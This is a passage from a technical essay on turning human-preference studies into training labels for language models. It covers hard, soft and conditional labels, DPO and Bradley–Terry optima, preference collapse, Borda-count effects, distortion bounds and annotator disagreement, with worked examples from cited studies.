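| Cima and colleagues | Crowdworkers who had not written the comments | 20 typical replies from each of seven model versions | Ratings, including guesses about persuasion |

The 2024 and 2026 studies measured different outcomes, which is enough to reconcile their results on tailoring. Crowdworkers guessed whether a reply would persuade someone else, and a reply can impress onlookers while irritating the person it addresses.

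The reversal on empathy is harder to explain. Bär and colleagues suggest that the platform had become more hostile and that users expected fewer consequences for hateful posts. That might explain why empathy stopped working, but it fits poorly with the success of the warnings. They also suggest people resent sympathy when they recognize it as machine-written, but the standard empathy messages, written by people, did about as badly.

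The choice of texts may explain some of it. Each standard strategy consisted of only five messages, so the success of "warnings" is the success of five particular warnings. The tailored strategies used a new text for every user, which gives a much better sample of what Llama 3 writes. Cima and colleagues instead showed raters the 20 replies closest to each version's average. None of those replies was toxic by their threshold, but 3 to 13 percent of everything the further-trained versions wrote was, so raters never saw the worst failures. The best-rated replies were also about a third longer than the generic ones, which may have helped raise their ratings.

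Yet another approach can work best when the purpose is different. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* examines more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter and finds the least hate after replies that stated an opinion without insults. The study did not assign replies at random, so these replies may have been more common in discussions that were already calmer.

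A label based on the 2021 experiment would have had good support for replies to xenophobic posts on Twitter at that time. By 2024, the same label would have favored messages that seemed to make users there less likely to delete their posts. A developer who keeps such labels should store the study's date, platform and outcome with them.

### General rules and rules for one prompt

Another way to deal with this variation is to write separate criteria for each prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared this with using the same criteria for every prompt. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. For each question, a stronger model used a reference answer to write a checklist, which had seven or eight items on average. A judge model scored the responses against the checklist, and training reinforced those with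 high scores. For comparison, they trained another version with the same four criteria for every question: correct, complete, concise and helpful.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. Its checklist requires the response to recommend about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours and to explain why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first. The general criteria give a judge only the word "correct" to apply here, so the judge must already know the right dose.

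The model trained on the general criteria did worse. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to criteria that miss what a particular question requires and the mistakes common in responses to it. But the question-specific checklists also contained information from the reference answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specific criteria. In a separate test on medical conversations, models scored 35.9 percent when trained with checklists written using reference answers, 32.0 percent with checklists written without them, and 23.9 percent with a judge's overall rating and no checklist. Specific criteria therefore seem to help even without the extra information, at least for a small model on questions with fairly definite answers.

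"Prefer replies that admit uncertainty" is a general criterion of the kind that did badly. A specific version might be "says that the safe period depends on how quickly the rice cooled" for the question about rice, and "gives the figure without hedging" for the boiling point of water at sea level. These versions distinguish two cases that the general rule treats alike. However, the ten-point effect no longer supports them directly. It gives a reason to look for places where a reply should admit uncertainty, but whoever writes the criteria has to choose those places using their own knowledge.

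A criterion can be specific about what a judge should check and still favor a plain, standard reply. In the experiment by Bär and colleagues, the five standard warnings worked better than the warnings written for each post, so developers don't always need to tailor the reply.

### A checklist for transport

1. Count the texts in the study. If there were only one or two, its margin of error applies to those texts, and a study with dozens of texts is worth more even if it had fewer readers.
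2. Put the study's texts side by side and write down everything that differs between them. Do the same for 20 random pairs from the dataset, and look for differences that appear in only one of the two lists.
3. List the kinds of prompt that the study left out. The invented study covered one question, so it provides no evidence about drug doses, legal deadlines or facts that nobody doubts.
4. Compare the readers, the platform and the year with those the model will face.
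5. Find out whose reaction the researchers measured, and whether those people did something or only gave an opinion.
6. Draw 50 pairs at random from the dataset and repeat the experiment on them. If 2,000 readers each judge one reply to ten of the questions, every pair gets 400 readings, and the standard error for a single pair is about five points. That is enough to estimate the average effect and to see roughly how much it varies. If the effect disappears or reverses for some kinds of prompt, remove the labels from those prompts.

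## How to write the labels and test them on individuals

Suppose the developer has repeated the experiment on 50 random pairs and removed the kinds of prompt on which the effect disappeared. The developer still has to decide how to handle each remaining pair. They can mark the uncertain reply as chosen, record a probability, attach a condition, prefer a reply that asks the user a question, or leave the pair out of the data.

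### Hard labels

A hard label makes sense when nearly everyone would choose the same response, or when a fact or a stated norm settles the choice. For example, labelers don't need survey data to reject a reply that gives the wrong drug dose.

A hard label also makes sense as a record of one person's choice. Suppose 10,000 people each compare the same two replies, and 5,500 choose the uncertain one. Each vote is a hard label, and together the votes preserve the 55 to 45 split in opinion. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats such a label as a single draw from an underlying probability, like one toss of a weighted coin.

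Training can recover that probability. Let $\Delta$ be the lead that a reward model gives uncertain replies over confident ones, and let $p$ be the share of labels that favor the uncertain reply. The average Bradley–Terry penalty is

$$-p\,\ln\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\,\ln\sigma(-\Delta)$$

Its slope is $\sigma(\Delta) - p$, so the penalty is lowest where $\sigma(\Delta) = p$, which means

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

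| Share of labels for the uncertain reply | Lead with the lowest penalty |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 100% | no finite value |

With the 10,000 votes, training would settle on a lead of 0.20. The labels that the developer copied from the study all point the same way, so $p$ is 1 and a larger lead always lowers the penalty. The lead stops growing only when the developer ends the training or some other setting limits it, so its final size does not depend on the ten-point effect.

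If a developer meant a label only as "the better choice for a stranger," its direction is right. But the penalty is the same whether the reply is only better on average or everyone prefers it.

### Soft labels

A soft label puts $p$ directly in the data. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) suggests estimating $p$ from, for example, the share of several people who vote for a response. A soft label makes sense when the developer has counted such votes for the pair itself or for pairs of the same kind.

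What the number does depends on the training method. Conservative DPO uses the weighted penalty above, with DPO's own scores, so training aims for a modeled probability of exactly $p$. The 2024 paper proposes a different penalty:

$$-\ln\sigma\big((2p-1)\,\Delta\big)$$

Here a label of 0.55 initially has a tenth of the effect of a hard label, because $2p-1$ is 0.10. But the penalty still falls as the lead grows, so there is again no finite optimum. This method did better than conservative DPO in the paper's experiments, especially when most labels showed only moderate confidence, but a language model supplied those labels. It may suit a developer who wants the best single reply. Conservative DPO is the better choice for scores that match how people divide, although a model that is then optimized for those scores may not divide its replies in the same way.

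Measuring $p$ separately for every pair takes many votes. Ten votes on a pair give a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so it is usually better to estimate one share for a whole type of prompt. Some developers have no votes and replace 1 with a guess such as 0.9, which limits the lead to 2.20. Converting a reward model's scores into probabilities doesn't help either if the model learned from labels that all favored the same side.

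The developer should also keep the individual votes and any comments, because a label of 0.55 can have several causes. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) lists an ambiguous item, an unsure annotator, genuine disagreement and more than one correct answer among the reasons people label the same item differently.

### Why 0.55 is not the share who prefer the reply

The invented study seems to supply a soft label of its own, the 55 percent from comparing random pairs of readers with ties counted as half. *Semiparametric outcome regression-based estimator of Mann–Whitney-type causal effect* gives the general formula for this kind of comparison, in which $i$ and $j$ are two different people:

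$$P(Y_{u,i} > Y_{c,j}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(Y_{u,i} = Y_{c,j})$$

When the outcome is yes or no, this always equals one half plus half the average effect. The 0.55 is therefore the ten-point effect in another form, and it would be the same if 95 percent of readers trusted the uncertain reply and 85 percent trusted the confident one.

For 0.55 to be the share of people who prefer the uncertain reply, it would also have to be true that readers who trust only one of the replies choose that one, and that readers who trust both or neither split evenly. Readers who trust both or neither could make up anywhere from 10 to 90 percent of the total. If they don't split evenly, the share who prefer the uncertain reply could be anything from 10 to 100 percent. A label of 0.55, with its lead of 0.20, would look like a measured preference even though nobody had measured preference.

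With ratings instead of yes-or-no answers, a comparison between people can favor the option that is worse for most of them. Even and Josse (2025), in *Rethinking the Win Ratio*, give an example with six patients. Four men do better with a treatment. Two women do worse with it, going from the best results in the group to the worst. If half of each sex receives the treatment and we compare every treated patient with every untreated one, the treatment wins only four of nine comparisons, although it helps two-thirds of the patients.

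Even and Josse recommend comparing people who share relevant traits, which gives the correct two-thirds here. This helps with ratings, provided the researchers recorded the right traits, but it doesn't correct the invented number. In the earlier example, where half the readers know the subject, the comparison gives 0.65 for those readers and 0.45 for the rest, which still averages to 0.55.

### Click counts, click shares and winners

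Jung and An tested how much accuracy a model loses when it learns only which option won. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on Upworthy's randomized headline tests, then measured how often each version picked the headline with more clicks per view in pairs from later tests. The version trained on the number of views and clicks for each headline was right in 87.4 percent of pairs. The version trained on each headline's share of the click rates in its test was right in 86.5 percent, and the version trained only on the winners of pairs with a clear difference was right in 85.5 percent. Without this training, the model was right in 53.7 percent when asked which headline it would click.

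The small lead of counts over shares could be chance. A cleaner comparison kept the first version's design and changed only what it learned from. Replacing counts with wins and losses lowered accuracy by 1.9 points (95 percent interval, 0.9 to 3.0). Predictions of effect size worsened more. The winners-only version predicted actual click rates better than a simple baseline, but its improvement was 29 percent smaller than that of the version trained on counts. Training on winners alone therefore predicts the direction of an effect fairly well, but its size less well.

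These accuracies are for easy cases, because each test pair was the most clearly separated one in its experiment. A third of the experiments had no pair that qualified. When pairs were ranked by the size of their gap, a smaller version of the model was right on 87.1 percent of the top third and 79.8 percent of the bottom third.

The percentages also describe headlines, not readers. In one test pair, 1.20 percent of visitors clicked the headline "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree," and 0.27 percent clicked the alternative. A developer could turn this result into three different labels:

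| Label | Value | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | 1 | The first headline got more clicks per view |
| Click share | 0.82 | With equal views, 82% of the clicks would go to the first headline |
| Comparison of two people, ties as half | 0.505 | Hardly anyone clicks either headline |

All three are correct, but none is the share of readers who prefer the first headline. Upworthy's archive has no data on individual readers, so Jung and An can report how an audience responded as a whole, but not who responded differently or whether a particular reader would have preferred the losing headline.

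### Conditional labels

A conditional label makes sense when the better response depends on some condition and that condition is in the model's input. In the invented example, readers who know the subject trust the uncertain reply more and the others trust it less. The developer could write two pairs with the same replies, choosing the uncertain reply when the user mentions knowing the subject and the confident reply when the user says the subject is new to them. Reward models score a response together with its prompt, so they can learn the difference. If the data contain only pairs in which the user knows the subject, the model may just learn that uncertain replies are better.

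The prompt is the first place to look for conditions. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful the same 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Features of the prompts explained 27 percent of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2 percent, or 7 percent with combinations of traits included. The researchers had chosen prompts ranging from benign to very harmful, which increases the share that prompt features explain, but the gap is large.

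Information about a particular person can still make predictions more accurate. In another of Jung and An's datasets, from a news site, a model guessed which article in a short list a reader had clicked. It was right 28.9 percent of the time when it saw only the titles and 38.2 percent when it also saw the reader's last ten clicks.

People don't necessarily want a reply to use such information. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one reply in each pair drew on a profile of the person. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred the personalized reply in 38.7 percent of comparisons and the other in 41.9 percent. When the instructions encouraged the model to use personal details whenever possible, the figures were 34.6 and 49.3 percent. This is another reason to rely on conditions that users state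 themselves.

Even when a condition is clear, annotators may disagree about which replies satisfy it. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators agreed 99.25 percent of the time on whether a user's preference applied to a situation, but they agreed on exactly which of four candidate replies were acceptable in only 62 percent of situations.

### Asking the user, or leaving the pair out

The developer can also label the policy of asking. The chosen response then asks the user something, and the rejected one guesses. Suppose a question costs the user $c$, the answer improves each later reply by $b$ on average, and the model will use it in $n$ replies. Asking is worthwhile when

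$$n\,b > c$$

In the invented example, $b$ is 0.05 trusted replies, so over 20 replies the benefit of asking the question could offset a burden equal to the value of one trusted reply. The label therefore makes sense at the start of a long conversation, when the user can answer easily and the answer would change later replies.

A study of single replies can't support this label because a question inconveniences the person immediately and helps them later. Raters need to see the whole conversation. The data should also include prompts where the chosen response is a direct answer, or the model may learn to ask a question every time.

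Leaving a pair out is right when the direction of the effect is in doubt, when nobody has measured a serious possible harm, or when people have no stable preference between the responses. A soft label of 0.5 is not a substitute, because conservative DPO would use it to push the two scores together even if the model already had a good reason to favor one response. Leaving the pair out avoids that pressure, though labels on similar pairs will still influence the model.

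### A test on the intended audience

None of these decisions shows whether the finished labels match what people choose. To find out, the developer can draw random pairs from the filtered dataset and show each pair to people from the audience the model will serve. Participants should see the responses in random order, without the labels, and be able to answer "no preference" or "can't judge." The developer should report how often their choices match the labels, overall, by subgroup and by type of prompt.

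For a percentage near 50, the 95 percent margin of error is about $98/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points, where $n$ is the number of judgments.

| Judgments | Margin overall | Margin for a group that makes up a fifth of them |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±6.9 points | ±15.5 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±6.9 points |

If 55 percent of 200 judgments match the labels, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 48 to 62 percent, so the labels may be no better than coin tosses. With 1,000 judgments, it runs from 52 to 58 percent. If a group or prompt type makes up a fifth of the data, a developer needs about 1,000 judgments in total to get 200 for that subset.

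These margins assume that every judgment comes from a different person and concerns a different pair. If 50 people judge 20 pairs each, and two judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 judgments give only as much precision as about 345 independent ones, and the overall margin widens to 5.3 points.

Whether 55 percent is good enough depends on what the label means. If each label is meant to record the particular user's preference, nearly half are wrong. If it is a default for strangers, 55 percent is weak support, and the breakdown by prompt type matters more. Suppose 65 percent of people choose the uncertain reply when the answer depends on circumstances, but only 35 percent do when the fact is well known. The developer should keep the labels favoring the uncertain reply for the first type of prompt and drop or reverse them for the second. If the labels are soft,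 the developer should compare $p$ with the share of people who choose each response. A match rate of 55 percent would be exactly right for labels of 0.55.

Replacing the human judges with a language model would defeat the purpose. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a general-purpose model's choices matched people's clear preferences only 59.6 percent of the time, and it favored personalized replies more often than people did. Jung and An found a similar bias in data on real clicks. Headlines with a question mark tended to lose, but the untrained Qwen model tended to pick them.

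### Ratings without a preference behind them

People's answers in such a test may not all express preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check this before they decide how to combine people's judgments. They draw on a long tradition in survey research. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four types:

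| Type | Example: one person's ratings of the same reply, out of 100 | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference but answers anyway | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
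| Measurement artifact: the person misreads the task or pays no attention | A reply that only repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, here not yet settled | A reply that agrees with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

The examples come from PRISM, the dataset of conversations that Kyrychenko and colleagues also used. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person's ratings of identical replies to an identical prompt differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as genuine. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the counts don't show how common each type is among all ratings. Some of the differences may also have a simpler explanation, because PRISM participants rated their first replies side by side. A plain greeting could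 have received a 10 next to a warmer one and a 100 next to a worse one.

How often people contradict themselves is also uncertain. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in PRISM, the same person's two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent. In a robustness check on a much wider pool of 43,933 pairs, 55 percent differed by that much. In PluriHarms, where people rated similar prompts but never the same one twice, 36 percent did.

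Ghafouri and colleagues then used PluriHarms to test whether inconsistency affects majority labels. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6 percent of the 150 prompts.

The paper's appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt. Compared with draws from all annotators, the majority changed on 17 prompts (11.3 percent) when only the more consistent half took part, and on 11 (7.3 percent) when only the less consistent half did. Together they come to 18.7 percent, so the headline figure may combine the two comparisons.

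Ghafouri and colleagues also use "consistent" in an unusual sense. They measured how much a person's ratings varied among prompts on one theme, such as child harm, compared with how much they varied among random prompts the same person had rated. But PluriHarms deliberately includes both mild and severe prompts, so someone who carefully tells them apart could look inconsistent by this measure. The dataset also concentrates on borderline cases, in which a small shift can change the majority. I would take the 18.6 percent as a warning that the choice of annotators can decide close labels, but I would not use it as an estimate for ordinary preference data. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

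Annotators' inconsistency may not average out over many judgments, because it may not be random. The less consistent annotators were also more lenient. Variable choices can still carry information, though. Someone who picks one response in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference, which a soft label can represent.

### Repeating the same comparison

A more direct check is to give people some of the same pairs again. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this after three days, without seeing their first answers. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent. The rate was 73.9 percent when they had first called a reply "much better" and 58.6 percent when they had called it "slightly better." (A change to "about the same" counted as a different answer.)

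Suppose that everyone has a favorite in each pair but picks it only with probability $q$, independently each time. The chance of giving the same answer twice is then

$$R = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{2R-1}\right)$$

For $R = 0.68$, $q$ is 0.80, so even a label that correctly named each person's favorite would match only about 80 percent of single judgments. The other 20 percent would look like disagreement with the label, although nobody actually preferred the other reply.

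The same model gives a rough correction. If a share $d$ of judgments goes against the label, the share of people whose favorite is the other reply is

$$m = \frac{d - (1-q)}{2q - 1}$$

Suppose 30 percent of judgments in the developer's test favor the confident reply. If people always gave the same answer, 30 percent of them would prefer it, but with $q$ at 0.80, only about 17 percent do. That figure is approximate because the correction assumes that everyone is equally consistent on every pair, and because an estimate of $R$ from 75 comparisons has a margin of error of at least ten points.

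Repeating some items adds little to the cost of the test. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats from anyone whose individual reliability matters. In their example, repeating 5 percent of 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. People who judge only 20 pairs can't provide that many repeats, but the developer can combine their answers to estimate $R$ for the whole group.

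Repeating a question doesn't catch every problem, because one person may always read "better" as "more informative" and another as "kinder," and both would answer consistently. The developer should also check that the same people choose the confident reply across different questions before calling the 17 percent a minority who prefer confident replies.

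## What training on averaged labels does to minority preferences

Suppose the developer's repeated tests do find a stable minority. Out of every 100 users, 70 prefer the uncertain reply on every one of 1,000 prompts, and the other 30 always prefer the confident one. (These numbers are also invented.) If the developer assigns each prompt one hard label by majority vote, all 1,000 labels will favor the uncertain reply. Copying the labels from a study with a positive average effect produces the same data, which doesn't show that anyone preferred the confident reply.

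The developer could instead ask one randomly chosen person about each prompt, which would yield about 300 labels for the confident reply, or give every pair a soft label of 0.7. Either method records the minority preference in the data, but training can still remove it from the model's replies.

### From 70 percent of labels to nearly all replies

Call the uncertain reply A and the confident reply B, and let $p$ be the share of labels that favor A. With soft labels or individual votes, the DPO loss is lowest when

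$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(A) - s(B)\,]\big) = p$$

Here $s(y)$ is again the shift in a reply's log-probability during training. If $\pi$ stands for the trained model's probabilities and $\pi_0$ for the starting model's, solving for the odds of A over B gives

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) explains that reinforcement learning with a reward model has the same optimum if the developer applies a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drift from the starting model.

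A common setting for $\beta$ is 0.1, which raises the odds in the labels to the tenth power and so turns a moderate majority into near-unanimity. The table assumes the starting model gives A and B equally often.

| Share who prefer A | Replies of type A, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |

In the last cell, the odds against the confident reply are nearly 4,800 to 1. About two of 10,000 conversations would contain it, although 3,000 of the users would prefer it. If the starting model's odds were nine to one in favor of the confident reply, the odds against it after training would still be about 530 to 1.

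If the developer doesn't penalize drift from the starting model, even the smallest majority determines every reply. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of two nearly tied responses in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. A model that only maximizes its score always gives the one with slightly more support, so a tiny change in opinion can switch all of its replies to the other.

The formula describes the optimum, but training often stops before reaching it, and a model that learns from many prompts at once can't set the odds for each prompt separately. A developer should therefore measure how often the finished model gives each kind of reply.

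### Preference matching

In a 2024 paper, Xiao and colleagues called this loss of minority preferences "preference collapse" and proposed a remedy that aims to match the model's replies to the way people divide. The idea is to reward the model for spreading its replies as well as for high scores. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(y)\,] + H(\pi)$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the model's replies, a measure of how evenly it spreads them. At the maximum, each reply's probability is proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the labels differ by $\ln(p/(1-p))$, so the odds of A over B are exactly $p/(1-p)$, or 70 to 30. For two replies, this is the same as setting $\beta$ to 1 and starting from a model that gives both equally often. A language model can write far more than two replies, and most possible strings of words are gibberish, so a practical version has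 to limit the spread to sensible replies.

Matching is not obviously better for users. If the model picks a reply at random in a 70 to 30 ratio, a user who prefers A gets it 70 percent of the time, and a user who prefers B gets it 30 percent of the time. The average user then gets the preferred wording in

$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 58\%$$

of conversations, compared with 70 percent if everyone gets A. The minority does much better, rising from nothing to 30 percent, but the majority loses more in total. For a default given to strangers, collapse onto the better reply is what the argument from expected benefit recommends.

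Matching makes more sense when someone will see many replies together. A user who asks for ten slogans wants variety, and a researcher who has a model imitate survey respondents needs answers in the right proportions. Even then, Shirali and colleagues advise against using a trained model to represent what a population wants.

### Why pooled comparisons favor middling replies

With two replies, pooling everyone's comparisons amounts to a majority vote. With three or more, the result is harder to interpret. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons from people with different preferences ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from the theory of voting. Shirali and colleagues restate the result for DPO. A response's normalized Borda count is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random alternative from the data:

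$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

Shirali and colleagues show how this can differ from average satisfaction with an example about summaries, in which three equally common types of user score three lengths as follows:

| User | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly prefers short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium summaries | 0 | 1 | 0 |
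| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average. But if each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, it beats each of the others in about 50.3 percent of comparisons and ranks first. Training would then favor the medium summary, even though nobody strongly wants that length.

The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developer includes. In another of their examples, two responses compete for first place, and raising the share of a third response in the data from 2 to 4 percent changes which of the two wins. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the winner would still change with infinitely many comparisons.

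To see whether this matters outside invented cases, they estimated how strongly different political groups favored each answer to 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer appeared in simulated comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. The estimates assume a particular link between people's answers and the strength of their preferences, so the exact counts are less informative than the fact that the problem is fairly common. A developer who adds many weak replies to a dataset, perhaps to teach the model what to avoid, may unintentionally change which good reply ranks first.

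### How much average satisfaction can be lost

One anonymous vote per person doesn't show how strongly anyone prefers a response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two populations can both pick response A over response B 70 percent of the time and still differ on which response has the higher average score. In one population, everyone scores A 0.85 points above B. In the other, 79.5 percent of people score A two points higher and 20.5 percent score B ten points higher, so B's average is 0.46 points higher. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn which response has the higher average score from anonymous comparisons alone.

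Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang measured the possible loss with a ratio called distortion. Distortion is the average satisfaction from the best fixed mix of responses, chosen with full knowledge of what everyone wants, divided by the average satisfaction from the mix a method learns. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and 2 means users get half the average satisfaction they could have had.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, summarize the main result. Suppose satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and a person picks one response over another with probability $\sigma(c\,d)$, where $d$ is the difference in that person's satisfaction and $c$ is how reliably people choose what they like better. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

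$$\frac{c}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{c}+1}{e^{c}-1}$$

in every case. The bound is 1.08 when $c$ is 1, 2.07 when it is 4, and 5.0 when it is 10. It gets worse as people choose more reliably because someone who always picks the preferred response gives no hint of how strong the preference is. Nash learning from human feedback reaches the bound. This method looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons.

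These are worst cases for a whole population, and a group within it can do worse than the average. Brodkey and colleagues therefore designed a method that learns from one comparison per user and from facts about the user, such as age group or expertise. It can serve different mixes to different people, and it achieves the same bound for every group on a list chosen in advance, even when the groups overlap. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favorite and the model is allowed to serve it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

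They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings both to simulate comparisons and to measure satisfaction. In the worst-served of six groups, distortion (lower is better) averaged 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. Choosing among the four coffees with equal probability gave 1.12. Learning from the whole population raised average satisfaction but left some groups worse off than a random choice of coffee would have.

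The researchers chose the groups after seeing the data, and every mix had to stay fairly close to equal shares, so the numbers may differ for a chatbot. The coffee results still show why a developer should report satisfaction by group, since average satisfaction rose across the population while it fell in several groups.

### Flattening without averaged labels

*Aligned but Flattened* shows that a model's answers can become too uniform even when it is trained on individual answers rather than averaged labels. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned six open models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, on World Values Survey data from 14 countries. They used the answers of 20 individual respondents per country and made sure those answers varied. The models then answered 31 questions in the role of other respondents, whom the prompt described by country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status.

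The diversity score measures how far apart the answers of people from different countries are, on a scale from 0 to 100. Real respondents scored 37.9. The models scored 17.5 to 31.2 before training and 0.5 to 10.6 afterwards, although their answers moved closer to those of the people they were imitating, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. Real respondents used an average of 3.6 different options per question, while the trained models used 1.1 to 1.7.

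The models sometimes converged on an answer other than the most popular one. When asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, 53.8 percent of real respondents said "somewhat," but nearly all of the trained models answered "not very much" every time. That option is near the middle of the scale, so it is seldom far from anyone's answer.

Two features of the design exaggerate the contrast with people. Zhang and colleagues had the models always give their single most likely answer, so a model that assigned almost equal probability to two answers would still give only one. Demographic facts also predict individual answers poorly, as Wang's European data showed, so even the best possible guesses for each description would vary much less than real people's answers do. Some of the diversity before training may have been stereotype or error, in which case losing it was an improvement.

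The scores still fell too far to dismiss. All the models used the same decoding before and after training, and a score of 0.5 means almost nothing in the description changed the answer. The result is a warning for projects such as *PLURAL* that train on individual respondents' preferences. Individual data let a model learn how people differ, but a developer has to check that it did.

Training can also lower a model's score for particular groups while raising its overall score. For the Nigerian respondents whom the models imitated worst, training on all 14 countries raised three models' scores and lowered the other three's. When Zhang and colleagues left the United States and Australia out of the training data, all six models got worse at imitating these respondents.

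### Keeping disagreement in the data

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of handling disagreement between raters. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five responses to prompts about gender. The 1,761 responses had about three raters each, and raters gave different scores to about 85 percent of them. The researchers then trained seven models with DPO on the toxicity ratings, using five versions of the data. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses.

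| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasize that keeping every rating worked about 53 percent better than majority vote. Another of their results is at least as informative about averaged labels: averaging several people's ratings of the same response did almost as well as keeping them all. This is because the strength of a minority's objections affects an average but not a majority vote. The experiment therefore gives a reason to avoid majority votes, but it is not evidence against averaging ratings of the actual response.

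The study also doesn't show whether minorities were happier with the models, because the outcome it measured was toxicity, as judged by another model. Keeping every rating may have helped partly by providing more training examples. The choice of raters mattered too. Men had about 18 percent lower odds than women of giving a response a higher toxicity rating, and models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than those trained on men's.

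Keeping disagreement in the labels doesn't always help. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three annotators labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on nearly half of the posts. In the test set, 42.6 percent of the disagreements were purely about whether a post was hateful or only offensive. The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a small language model. One learned from majority labels, one from soft labels, and one from each annotator's own labels, with a separate output for each of 106 annotators.

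| Trained on | Accuracy when annotators agreed | Accuracy when they disagreed | Average confidence in hateful-or-offensive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Each annotator's labels | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no training method can recover what the majority vote discarded, and that the problem must be fixed when people annotate the posts. The accuracy figures only weakly support this, because accuracy was measured against the majority's answer. If opinion on a post is evenly divided, the majority among three annotators is random, and no model could predict it. The version with separate outputs also averaged them before answering, which merged the individual views again.

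The confidence figures are more useful, because a developer could send contested posts to a person when the model's confidence is low. The version trained on majority labels assigned much higher confidence to its errors than the version trained on individual labels did.

With three annotators, a two-to-one split may mean one person misread the post. Muhumuza and colleagues compared the words annotators highlighted to justify their labels. In 58 percent of pairs who disagreed about hateful or offensive posts, the highlighted words overlapped by more than half. Careless reading therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the disagreement, though we can't tell from the data whether the disagreement reflects lasting differences between communities.

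### Preferences that none of the responses express

A minority preference can also disappear before anyone assigns a label. If a grieving user would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, but both responses in the pair are secular, their choice can't reveal that preference.

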